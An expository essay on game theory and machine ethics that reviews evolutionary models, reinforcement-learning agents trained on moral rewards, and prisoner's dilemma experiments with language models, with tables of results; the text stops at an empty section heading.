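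A commitment can change an agent's incentives. Suppose two agents agree before a single prisoner's dilemma that anyone who defects on a cooperator must give up points as compensation. Defecting on a cooperator earns 2 points more than cooperating, so compensation of more than 2 points makes it unprofitable. Agents that play repeatedly can use a similar rule for apologies. An agent that defects once, apologises and goes back to cooperating still comes out ahead if it gives up fewer than 2 points to apologise. Such an apology is therefore little evidence of regret, and even an agent that gives up more may do so only to keep a useful partner.

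Han and Pereira are functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. They model guilt as a rule of thumb that affects how an agent behaves after wronging another, and they do not claim that the agent feels anything. This is enough to study whether guilt helps cooperation evolve. It also means that an agent can have this kind of guilt even if selection has kept it only because it benefits the agent.

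In a model from 2009, agents evolved moral rules, and each agent had its own set that determined how it dealt with others. The researchers compared agents that had very few attributes with agents that had family relations, a memory or a reputation. Ethical behaviour evolved only under certain settings of family relations and reputation. The researchers did not identify memory as a condition, although tit for tat requires only that an agent remember how its partner behaved.

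*Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* offers another explanation of how agents might come to follow norms that require sacrifice. Its agents play a social dilemma and a second game, in which they may need to avoid conflict or decide who takes which role. A moral system that promotes cooperation in the first game can also help them in the second, and this additional benefit allows the system to evolve. The paper's examples of mutually beneficial moral values that could spread this way include fairness and loyalty, but also deference to superiors, which not everyone will admire.

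### What a simulation can establish

Arnold argues that Axelrod's research design was fundamentally flawed. Axelrod ran a model, worked out why certain strategies had done well and drew general conclusions about cooperation. According to Arnold, small changes to the setup can overturn nearly all of these conclusions. For example, Bernd Lahno designed a strategy called ENVY that defects at least as often as its partner. It usually does about as well as tit for tat and holds up better under random disturbances.

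Forgiveness is not always an advantage either. Researchers can avoid choosing the entrants arbitrarily by including every strategy up to some level of complexity. Simple machines with at most two internal states can follow 26 different strategies. When all of them compete, the evolutionary winner is Grudger, which never forgives.

Axelrod also thought that cooperation depended on agents having to meet again, but a simulation by Rudolf Schüßler shows that it can be the better choice even when they don't. In the simulation, agents can leave a partner whenever they like, so an agent could defect and then move on to another. But cooperators tend to stay together, so most of the agents looking for a partner will also defect and leave.

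Arnold concludes that simulations of this kind prove only that certain assumptions lead to a certain result, not that the result occurs in the real world or even that it could. His main example of this gap is a 1987 experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski on sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes swim towards a predator in pairs to inspect it. Milinski used a mirror to simulate a partner. When the reflection seemed to stay behind, the real fish stopped advancing, as if it were playing tit for tat. But it might have stopped because approaching a predator alone is more dangerous. Ten years later, Milinski and a co-author accepted that they could not tell from the data whether the fish were cooperating at all.

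Arnold does consider proofs of possibility valuable if they show that something people had thought impossible can happen, if they supply the missing part of an otherwise good explanation, or if researchers could in principle find the same mechanism at work in a real case. Axelrod's tournaments arguably meet the first condition, since few people would have expected such a simple program to beat so many elaborate ones. The mechanism is also easier to find in artificial agents than in fish, because artificial agents are already programs and a designer who sets their rewards knows exactly what the payoffs are. The designer is much less likely to know which other agents those agents will meet.

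Even an accurate simulation could not establish that the surviving strategy is right. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, discusses a well-known example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Two agents divide ten slices of cake. Each demands 3, 5 or 7 slices, and neither gets anything if they demand more than 10 in total. If successful demands spread, most starting populations end up with everyone demanding half. But a population can also settle into a mixture in which three-sevenths of the agents demand 3 and the rest demand 7. Agents in this mixture all average 3 slices, while an agent that demanded a fair half would average only about 2.1, because it would get nothing from a partner that demanded 7. The same process that usually produces fairness would then eliminate any fair agent that appeared.

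Volkov also reports the deeper objection that such models leave out morality itself. The philosopher Justin D'Arms pointed out that if agents learn to demand half simply because greed earns less, they have no need to feel guilty about being greedy. Other critics add that moral agents disapprove of wrongdoers and want them punished. Volkov replies that modellers can include such emotions if they define them by their function, and presents his own model as proof. His reply is convincing for anyone who accepts functionalism about emotions, but others will regard the simulated guilt as just another pattern of behaviour.

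Simulations and evolutionary theory also help little in choosing between moral outlooks that can all survive. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico study care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, five concerns on which people are said to base their moral judgements. They model each as a change to the payoffs of a game with two players and two moves, and find that all five are evolutionarily stable. Someone who thinks obedience to authority has no moral value could accept this result without changing their mind.

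## Experiments with agents trained on moral rewards

Most of the programs in Axelrod's tournaments followed a strategy that a person had written. An agent trained by reinforcement learning finds its own strategy as it plays. After each move it receives a reward, a number the designer has defined, and updates its estimate of the reward that move will bring in that situation, including later rewards. It usually picks the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random to see whether something else works better. The reward is normally the agent's payoff in the game. To train an agent on a moral standard, the designer computes the reward from that standard instead, for example by adding both agents' payoffs.

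### Five moral rewards, tested in pairs

Tennant and colleagues trained one selfish type of agent and five moral types, and paired each type with itself and with every other type. Each agent saw only the two moves of the previous round. A pair played 10,000 rounds of one game, choosing moves entirely randomly at first and without any randomness by the end, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows how the agents played in the final round of that game.

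| Agent | Reward in each round | With a selfish learner | With its own type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | Both defect | Both defect |
| Utilitarian | Sum of the two payoffs | Cooperates, partner defects | Both cooperate |
| Rule-following | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | Cooperates, partner defects | Both cooperate |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between payoffs ÷ their sum) | Both defect | Both defect in half the runs |
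| Kind | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Cooperates, partner defects | Both cooperate |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness | Cooperates, partner defects | Both cooperate |

The utilitarian and kind agents learned exactly the behaviour they were rewarded for. With these payoffs, cooperating raises the total payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, and the kind agent receives a reward of 5 for cooperating with anyone. Neither agent has a reason to stop cooperating when its partner defects, so the selfish learner exploited both in every run.

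Tennant and colleagues call the rule-following agent deontological, but its rule is narrower than universalization, since it forbids only defecting on a partner that has just cooperated. After its partner defects, both moves earn the agent 0, so it may retaliate but gains nothing by doing so. Against a fixed program that always defects, it ended up defecting in about half the runs, as one would expect of an indifferent agent. Yet it cooperated with the selfish learner in every run, and its reward doesn't explain the difference. A designer who wants an agent to retaliate has to reward retaliation rather than just permit it.

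The equality agent earns 1 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0.4 when one agent exploits the other. Two such agents therefore have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and they split evenly between the two. With a selfish partner, the equality agent protects itself by defecting. But it also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, which its reward should have discouraged. Tennant and colleagues traced this to slow learning, and the exploitation disappeared when they extended training from 10,000 rounds to 50,000.

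Slow or incomplete learning may affect other results too. The selfish learner defected in every run, even against tit for tat. It valued each round at 0.9 times the one before, so against tit for tat, always cooperating was worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30 points, while always defecting was worth 4 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9), or 22. The theorems on repeated games describe what is best for a self-interested agent, and this learner failed to find it, so its constant defection is poor evidence that self-interest rules out cooperation.

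In the other two games, the selfish learner's behaviour was less predictable:

| Outcome | Volunteer's Dilemma (payoffs 5, 4, 1, 2) | Stag Hunt (payoffs 4, 5, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner and a utilitarian, rule-following, kind or mixed agent both cooperate | Over 40% of runs | Over 55% |
| Selfish learner and equality agent both cooperate | 34% | 45% |
| Two equality agents both defect | 40% | 48% |

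Neither figure in the first row is what a fully trained selfish agent would produce. Against a partner that always cooperates, such an agent should always defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma and always cooperate in the Stag Hunt, since each choice earns 5 instead of 4. The agents probably did not fully learn this because every partner starts by moving at random. Against a random partner, cooperating and defecting both earn an average of 3 in either game, so early experience gives the learner no immediate reason to favour one move. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 2.

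How much an agent explores also makes a large difference. In a further test, the agents moved at random only 5% of the time throughout. Pairs of utilitarian agents then settled on each of the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma about equally often, so at least one agent defected about three times out of four. They never gathered enough experience to correct their early estimates of which move was better. The rule-following and kind agents still learned to cooperate, because their rewards depend directly on their own moves, whereas a utilitarian agent has to separate the effect of its own move from that of its partner's.

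This argument for simple rules over consequences is practical and has little to do with which is morally better. It also means that a designer cannot tell how an agent will behave just from its reward. In the main experiment, the utilitarian, rule-following and kind agents all produced more equal payoffs than the equality agent, even though its reward formula should have made it the best at this. They did better because they reliably cooperated with one another.

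### Mixed populations and the choice of partner

Agents that can choose their partners might avoid exploiters, which would give even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi tested this in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), using populations of 16 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They left out the mixed agent and added an antisocial opposite of each remaining moral type. The four antisocial types are rewarded, respectively, for minimising the total payoff, making payoffs unequal, defecting on anyone, and defecting on partners that have just cooperated. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw everyone's last move, chose a partner and played one round.

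Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority did best, with about 70% of agents cooperating by the end. With a rule-following majority, about 60% did. The rule-followers themselves cooperated almost all the time, but they had learned to choose defectors as partners.

The reward led rule-followers to choose defectors as partners. A rule-follower lost 5 points if it defected on an agent that had cooperated last time. Agents moved at random 5% of the time during training, so about one move in 40 was an accidental defection. The average penalty was therefore about 0.125 for playing with a cooperator and zero for playing with a defector, which made playing only with defectors the safest way to keep the rule. The rule-followers still cooperated with these partners, who defected on them and prospered. Rule-followers earned lower game payoffs than any other type, though they often did very well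 by their own moral reward.

People also sometimes avoid situations in which they might have obligations. An artificial agent does this because its designer penalized it for breaking a duty but did not reward it for fulfilling one. Rewarding the agent for cooperating with cooperators would have made them attractive partners.

Partner choice did little to make selfish agents cooperate. In an earlier experiment, Hailes, Musolesi and another colleague had found that a population of only selfish learners could learn to cooperate, because selfish agents prefer to play with cooperators. In the mixed populations, many agents had other preferences, and defecting didn't make selfish agents unpopular. They mostly defected, except where equality agents were in the majority. There a selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time, roughly as often as the equality agents did. Tennant and colleagues infer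 that the majority led it to cooperate more, although the similar rates don't show how.

Reputation can make cooperation advantageous only if enough agents act on it in the right way. The theory of indirect reciprocity assumes that agents with good reputations refuse to help those with bad ones. Moral agents that each follow a decent-sounding standard may not refuse such help, and the rule-followers in these experiments did the opposite.

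### Environments that reward ethical conduct

Tennant and colleagues gave each agent a single standard and let it meet whatever partners it met. Another group started from the conduct it wanted and worked out which rewards would produce it. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, illustrate the problem with two agents walking along a street where a piece of rubbish blocks the way. An agent can shove it aside, perhaps into the other agent, or take the time to push it to a bin. Each wants to arrive quickly and unhurt. These are the average payoffs, the row agent's first:

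| | Partner uses the bin | Partner shoves it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bin | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| Shove it aside | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

This game resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that both agents are better off when both shove the rubbish aside than when both use the bin. An agent can guarantee itself 5.45 by shoving, so no threat of retaliation could get two self-interested agents to settle for 5.30, however long they expected to go on meeting. If using the bin is right, it must be because of something the payoffs omit, such as the interests of other people who use the street. A moral reward can protect those people even though reciprocity between the two agents cannot.

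Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues added a penalty of 10 for throwing rubbish at the other agent and a reward of 10 for putting it in the bin. Using the bin loses an agent 1.08 points whichever policy its partner follows, so any expected bonus above that would have made it the better choice. The researchers used a stricter test that required the worst result of behaving ethically to beat the best result of not doing so, which meant making up a gap of 2.01 points.

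| Rewards during training | Episodes in which someone gets hurt | Rubbish ends up in the bin | Average steps to destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual payoff only | 63% | 13% | 3.68 |
| With the penalty | 0% | 45% | 4.05 |
| With the penalty and the reward | 0% | 100% | 4.08 |

The penalty alone ended the violence but left much of the rubbish at the side of the street. The researchers therefore divide ethical rewards into a penalty for breaking a requirement and a bonus for praiseworthy acts beyond what is required.

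Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, turned the idea into a general method. They keep each agent's individual objective separate from an ethical objective that all agents share. An agent's policy is ethical if, given what the others do, no other policy would incur less punishment or earn more praise. In an ethical equilibrium, every agent follows such a policy. In a best-ethical equilibrium, each also does as well for itself as it can without ceasing to be ethical. The designer then combines the two objectives into one reward:

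individual reward + w × ethical reward

The main theorem is that, under certain conditions, some finite weight w makes the best-ethical policy the best choice for every agent, whatever the others do.

Suppose an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 also receives an ethical reward, with weight w, of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 + w and defecting earns 5. Against a defector, cooperating earns w and defecting earns 1. When w is above 2, the agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does. When w is between 1 and 2, it cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, as *homo moralis* does at intermediate degrees of morality. A designer who adds a small ethical reward and stops after seeing some cooperation could therefore end up with an agent that defects only against those who cooperate with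 it.

The proof rules out unethical policies one at a time. Each scores lower on the ethical objective than the ethical policy does, so a large enough weight on that objective makes its overall score lower too. If there are finitely many situations and moves, there are finitely many policies that don't randomize, and the designer can use the largest of these weights.

The most restrictive condition is that each agent must have a policy that is ethically best regardless of what the others do. "Cooperate" meets this condition in the example, but equality does not, because an agent that wants equal payoffs should cooperate with a cooperator and defect on a defector. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for standards that depend on the partner's conduct, which include most ideas of reciprocity.

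The second condition is that a weight large enough when all the other agents behave ethically must also be large enough in every other case. The researchers calculate the weight only for the first case and assume that this condition holds. It does with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because an agent needs a weight of 2 to resist exploiting a cooperator and only 1 to cooperate with a defector. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, however, a weight just above 1 would keep two cooperators cooperating, but an agent would need more than 2 to cooperate with a defector, so two agents that began by defecting could continue to defect. A sufficient weight exists, but this method would miss it.

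The theorem also concerns which policy is best, and an agent still has to find it. The selfish learner, for example, never learned how to profit from tit for tat. This kind of failure is less likely in an ethical environment, where an agent's best policy doesn't depend on the other agents and is therefore easier to find.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two agents gather apples and each needs ten to survive. When both reach for the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Agents can put apples into a donation box or take them out. An agent loses 1 point when it donates, but it earns an ethical reward of 0.7 if it has more than it needs and the box has room. An agent that takes from the box when it already has enough receives an ethical penalty of 1.

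Considering only the immediate reward, an agent with a surplus and no apple nearby should donate if 0.7w is greater than 1, so w must be above about 1.43. The weights the researchers calculated were higher, from 1.9 to 2.6 depending on the size of the box, presumably because an agent that is donating cannot gather at the same time. With these weights, the agents behaved very differently:

| Environment | Less efficient agent's apples | More efficient agent's apples | Both survive |
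|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 40% |
| Box holds 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 100% |
| Box holds 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 100% |
| Box holds 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 100% |

The weaker agent has little to offer the stronger one, so under Gauthier's theory it would have a weak claim to be helped. Here it survives because the designer decided that it should. The researchers acknowledge that their method would make agents pursue a mistaken or malicious ethical reward just as reliably as a good one, and they recommend that an expert in ethics oversee any real use.

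### Virtues, and several values at once

Designers usually care about more than one value. The obvious way to combine values is to weight each one and add them up, as Tennant and colleagues did with their mixed agent. When equality and kindness had equal weight, the agent behaved like the kind agent rather than a blend of the two, and was just as easy to exploit. It started to defend itself only when equality had more than 80% of the weight, and it then behaved like a pure equality agent.

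A weighted sum of an agent's own reward and an ethical reward often rules out compromises. Suppose an agent can choose between three policies. One scores 10 on its own interests and 0 on ethics, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. If ethics has a weight of w, the three are worth 10, 10w and 4 + 4w. The compromise beats the first only if w is above 1.5, and beats the second only if w is below about 0.67, so the agent will not choose it at any weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but avoid it in their own method, because they want ethics to take priority rather than a compromise.

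An agent can also rank its objectives, using the second only to choose between policies that are equally good on the first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this in the apple game with the five-apple box. When ethics came first, both agents survived, although the more efficient one ended up with about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. When self-interest came first, the agents ignored the box and only the more efficient one survived. The researchers prefer to change the environment because a designer cannot count on other people's agents to rank ethics first.

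Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, gave agents separate character traits instead of a single score for each move. A hundred agents live on an island without food and cross bridges each day to look for it. Honesty governs whether they tell others where the food is or lie, courage governs whether they rescue those who fall into the water, and generosity governs whether they share food. Each trait is a number between −1 and 1, following Aristotle's model of virtue as a mean between two extremes, such as courage between cowardice and recklessness. After each choice, the agent strengthens or weakens the trait involved, depending on whether the result served its idea of a good life.

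Stenseke compared three such ideas. Selfish agents value only their own food and safety. A second group wants praise from others and wants to avoid blame. A third combines selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the traits of a more successful agent with the same idea of a good life. The table gives the average death rate on the study's own scale:

| What the agents value | Death rate | With copying |
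|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | – |
| Their own food and safety | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless aims | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Selfish agents died most often, because they never rescued anyone or shared a surplus. The rules for rescue may explain why praise helped less than one might expect. The strength of the current, s, is a random number from −1 to 1. A rescue succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2, and if it fails, both agents drown. If nobody else would help, an attempt saves (1 − s)/2 lives on average and loses (1 + s)/2, a net gain of −s, so it is worth making only when s is below 0. Agents attempt a rescue when their courage exceeds s, so the best level of courage is 0, Aristotle's mean. But agents that want praise earn it for any rescue attempt, which pushes their courage towards recklessness.

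Of the agents in these experiments, the praise-seekers most resemble people who do good for their reputation. They did more good than selfish agents, but they responded to what others praised, which was not always what helped. Copying successful neighbours didn't correct this, because each agent judged success by its existing values. Copying made matters much worse among selfish agents.

Stenseke's agents never face a conflict between virtues because each situation involves only one. He lists this as one of the obstacles to using them in the real world. He also points out that the death rate is a utilitarian measure and could miss values such as equality, respect and justice.

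### Whether a moral reward makes an agent moral

A reinforcement learner learns to maximise the reward it receives. Tennant and colleagues describe their moral rewards as intrinsic to the agent, while Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe theirs as incentives that a designer builds into the environment. The learning algorithm handles both in the same way. The kind agent is as self-interested, in the game theorist's sense, as the selfish one, because it cooperates to earn more of the reward its designer chose.

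Still, the kind agent differs from one that cooperates only to avoid retaliation. It continues to cooperate with a partner that exploits it, and would do so with one that could never respond, which prudence fails to secure. However, this kindness depends on the moral reward, and the agent could unlearn it if it kept learning after its designer removed that reward.

The moral agents also differ in what they intend, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense. If cooperating no longer helped the partner and lost the agent a point, a utilitarian agent trained under the new payoffs would not cooperate. The kind agent still would, because its reward depends only on the move being labelled cooperation, so it doesn't intend its partner's gain. The two agents had identical records in the pairwise prisoner's dilemma, and only a change in the game would show which of them had learned anything about its partner's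 welfare.

The measures of success don't show which reward is better. Tennant and colleagues judged outcomes by the total payoff, the equality of payoffs and the lower of the two payoffs. The utilitarian and equality rewards already train agents to increase the first two, so anyone who rejects those standards as rewards has little reason to accept them as a test. Successful training doesn't show this either, since the same algorithm taught some agents to be kind and the antisocial agents to be aggressive.

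## Experiments with language-model agents

The reinforcement learners described so far began by moving at random and learned about cooperation only from their rewards. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing about promises, betrayals and the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers can put it straight into a game by describing the situation and asking for a move. These experiments are quick to run, but the model's moves may depend as much on the description as on the payoffs.

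### Business decisions with a moral side

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, nine models played John, a businessman who deals with a rival or partner called Kate, in three scenarios. In the first, two companies train competing language models and share out each month's new users. Suppose there are 88. If both companies respect people's privacy, each gets 44. If only one trains on private chats and emails, it gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both do, journalists notice, the market shrinks to 60 users and each company gets 30. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The second scenario has the same payoffs, but the companies choose between a safe cleaning product and a cheaper one that harms the environment. In the third, two partners have signed a contract to pool their earnings, and each can report them truthfully or report nothing.

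Each scenario also had a public goods version, in which John decided how much to pay or report. Kate was a program that either always cooperated or always defected. In half the runs, a company went bankrupt if its monthly profit fell below 20. The researchers did not tell the models what to aim for. A model's morality score was the share of rounds in which it cooperated. In the public goods version, the score was the share of the full amount that it contributed.

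Averaged over the moral scenarios, scores ranged from 8% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to 76% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Every model cooperated more in these scenarios than under a neutral description. GPT-4o, for example, went from 20% to 68%. The models differed sharply in how they answered a defector. The table shows how often six of them cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they did not risk bankruptcy:

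| Model | Privacy: Kate cooperates | Privacy: Kate defects | Product: Kate cooperates | Product: Kate defects | Contract: Kate cooperates | Contract: Kate defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 25% | 95% | 37% | 83% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 75% | 62% | 80% | 100% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 62% | 57% | 62% | 100% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 30% | 2% | 23% | 12% | 100% | 2% |
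| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 32% | 18% | 37% | 43% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated with cooperators and mostly retaliated against defectors in all three scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever cooperated with anyone. Yet it did reciprocate in the public goods version of the contract scenario, where it reported all its earnings to an honest partner and about 10% to a dishonest one.

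The score treats all retaliation as a moral failing, which is doubtful in the contract scenario. A partner who reports nothing has broken the agreement, and many people would say this releases the other partner from it. In the other two scenarios, however, defection harms users or the environment, and Kate's misconduct does not weaken their claims. Claude retaliated in those scenarios too, at the expense of outsiders. GPT-4o came closer to drawing this distinction, cooperating in only 7% of rounds with a partner who broke the contract but in 75–80% of rounds with a defecting rival in the scenarios where its own defection would have harmed outsiders. In the public goods version, though, it fully honoured the contract with a partner who never did, so it was probably not following a principle.

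GPT-4o also treated defecting rivals better than cooperative ones, as *homo moralis* does at intermediate degrees of morality. But its behaviour was erratic. In the privacy scenario, it cooperated 40% of the time against a cooperative rival, and the spread of its scores shows that it always cooperated in two runs and never did in the other three.

Most models scored highest in the contract scenario and lowest in the privacy scenario, so they protected outsiders less than a partner. The researchers suggest the relationship may explain this, since Kate is a partner in the contract scenario and a competitor in the others. The explicit promise may also matter. The threat of bankruptcy lowered every model's score, sometimes drastically. In the privacy scenario, Claude's cooperation with a cooperative rival fell from 100% to 2%.

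Newer models have replaced all nine. The token-budget experiment tested some of their successors, but it has no payoff matrix, so its results are hard to compare with these. The closest follow-up studies are two from 2026 that used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly with small or inexpensive models, to find out what changes cooperation rates.

### Wording, layout and units

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of a model play ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One prompt named the game and called the moves "cooperate" and "defect". Another gave the same payoffs but described the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person. Both told the model to maximise its points. The researchers also tried three layouts for a short description of the agent's character, which told it to maximise its long-term payoff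 and look for patterns that it could exploit. The table gives the change in the cooperation rate in percentage points:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to moral wording | +19.3 | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2 |
| Character in prose to bullet points | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Character in prose to a table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

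Moral wording clearly raised cooperation only in GPT-5.2. The changes for Claude and Gemini could be due to chance, and DeepSeek's was small. Layout had a much larger effect in three of the four models. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when its character was described in prose, and in 23% when almost the same words were laid out as a list.

Part of this difference comes from the two copies reacting to each other. Switching from prose to bullet points shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points against a copy of itself, but by an average of only 27 points against four fixed programs, including tit for tat and an unconditional defector. A format change can also have a larger effect against the fixed programs. Prose and the table gave almost identical results when two copies of GPT-5.2 met, but differed by an average of 59 points against the programs. A developer who tested the model only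 against itself would have missed that 59-point difference.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma (0, 2, 6 and 10) by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this makes no difference, because it changes only the units, not the agents' preferences or the equilibria. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and this threshold is always 1/3 because the factor cancels out. Five models played copies of themselves in 10,000 ten-round games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each agent also received one line telling it that it was either cooperative or selfish.

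The last two columns show how many percentage points more an agent cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative instead of selfish. A negative number means the "selfish" agents cooperated more.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Effect of persona, penalties of at most 0.1 or 1 | Effect of persona, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
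| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. The other models changed less, and not always in the same direction, so averaging all five hides much of the effect. Cooperation changed most at the small end of the scale. Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle fractions differently because payoffs below 1 are rare in their training text, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations.

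At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt gave them a selfish persona, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. The story may partly explain this, because it is set in a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police. But that would not explain why Claude and Gemini reversed their behaviour when only the numbers changed. A designer cannot assume that telling an agent to be cooperative will make it cooperate.

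Within each model, changing the units also had about twice as much effect in some languages as in others. Han and colleagues do not attribute this to culture, because the prompts were not exact translations. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward.

There is some evidence that models' choices are stable when a scenario is reworded. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* tested paraphrases of two scenarios on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and found that morality scores changed by only about 2 percentage points on average. But in three of the four combinations of model and scenario, the model already cooperated always or almost never, which left little room for the score to vary. The tests therefore show that some choices are firm, but they do not establish that wording seldom matters.

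### Fixed patterns and adaptation

A self-interested agent in a repeated game should pay attention to its partner, since only the partner can reward or punish it. Han and colleagues measured whether their models did so by estimating the four probabilities that define a memory-one strategy. As before, p₁ to p₄ are the chances of cooperating after both agents cooperated, after only the agent did, after only its partner did, and after neither did. From these they calculated two quantities:

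reciprocity = (p₁ + p₃)/2 − (p₂ + p₄)/2

persistence = (p₁ + p₂)/2 − (p₃ + p₄)/2

Reciprocity is how much more often an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated. Persistence is how much more often it cooperates after cooperating itself. Tit for tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. In all five models, persistence was greater than reciprocity, though only slightly for Claude. Qwen's reciprocity was negative, so it cooperated less often after its partner had cooperated.

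Agents can show persistence without copying their own last moves. If half the agents in a sample always cooperated and half always defected, their combined persistence would be 1 even though none of them looked at any previous move. The personas divided Qwen's agents in roughly this way. Under either explanation, the partner has less influence than the theory of reciprocity would suggest.

In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) examined how the play of Qwen 2.5 models changes over a ten-round public goods game. The models came in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each of four players had 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly at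 every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

The largest model could adjust its contributions to those of others, but it did not do so during the game. When Teo stated the others' average contribution and asked for a reply, the model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token they gave, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. It also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Yet when the prompt announced the last round, it still contributed at every setting but one. Teo concludes that the models identify the type of game, retrieve a suitable level of cooperation and keep to it, instead of working out what to do each round.

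This conclusion may not apply to stronger models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games and capable models did defect in the last round. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also responded strongly to Kate's behaviour in the business scenarios.

This difference matters for judging whether the cooperation was ethical. An agent that defects as soon as it recognises the last round was cooperating out of prudence. If an agent keeps contributing because it has settled on a fixed amount, prudence is not its reason, since in the last round it gives up a payoff and can expect nothing in return. But this does not make the agent moral, because it may have failed to notice that its incentives had changed, and a habit of defecting would have been equally persistent.

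### Whether conduct that shifts with wording can be moral

Such shifts matter to a definition based on dispositions, but not to one based only on acts. GPT-5.2 is disposed to cooperate with a copy of itself when its character is described in prose, but mostly not when the description is a list. This is a stable fact about the model, but nobody would call it a moral disposition, because the layout of the description makes no difference to the partner.

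Some changes in wording can reasonably affect a model's behaviour. Adding to a prompt that John signed a contract gives a reason to report his earnings honestly, and a moral agent should respond to it. Calling a move exploitation is less clear. The payoffs are the same, so the partner loses no more than before, but the word might remind the model of a loss it had overlooked, as people often need to be reminded. This defence does not apply when a model responds to a change of units or layout.

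Human cooperation also varies with the description of a game and the size of the stakes. Han and colleagues point out that the effects of stakes on people are usually modest and tend to go in the same direction within a game, whereas the same change of units shifted their models' behaviour in different directions. We accept that people can act morally even if they are sometimes inconsistent, but we trust them less if trivial changes repeatedly alter what they do. By the same standard, most of these models would be unreliable partners in Gauthier's sense.

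Consistency alone does not show that an agent behaves ethically, since a program that always defects is perfectly consistent. A better test would check that the agent's choice stays the same when the experimenter alters only the format or the units, but changes when the experimenter alters how much the partner stands to lose. Even an agent that passed might be following the prompt's instructions. Ye and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to maximise its own points, so when two copies cooperated in 98% of rounds, they may have done so to earn points rather than to treat each other well.

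### Training models on moral standards

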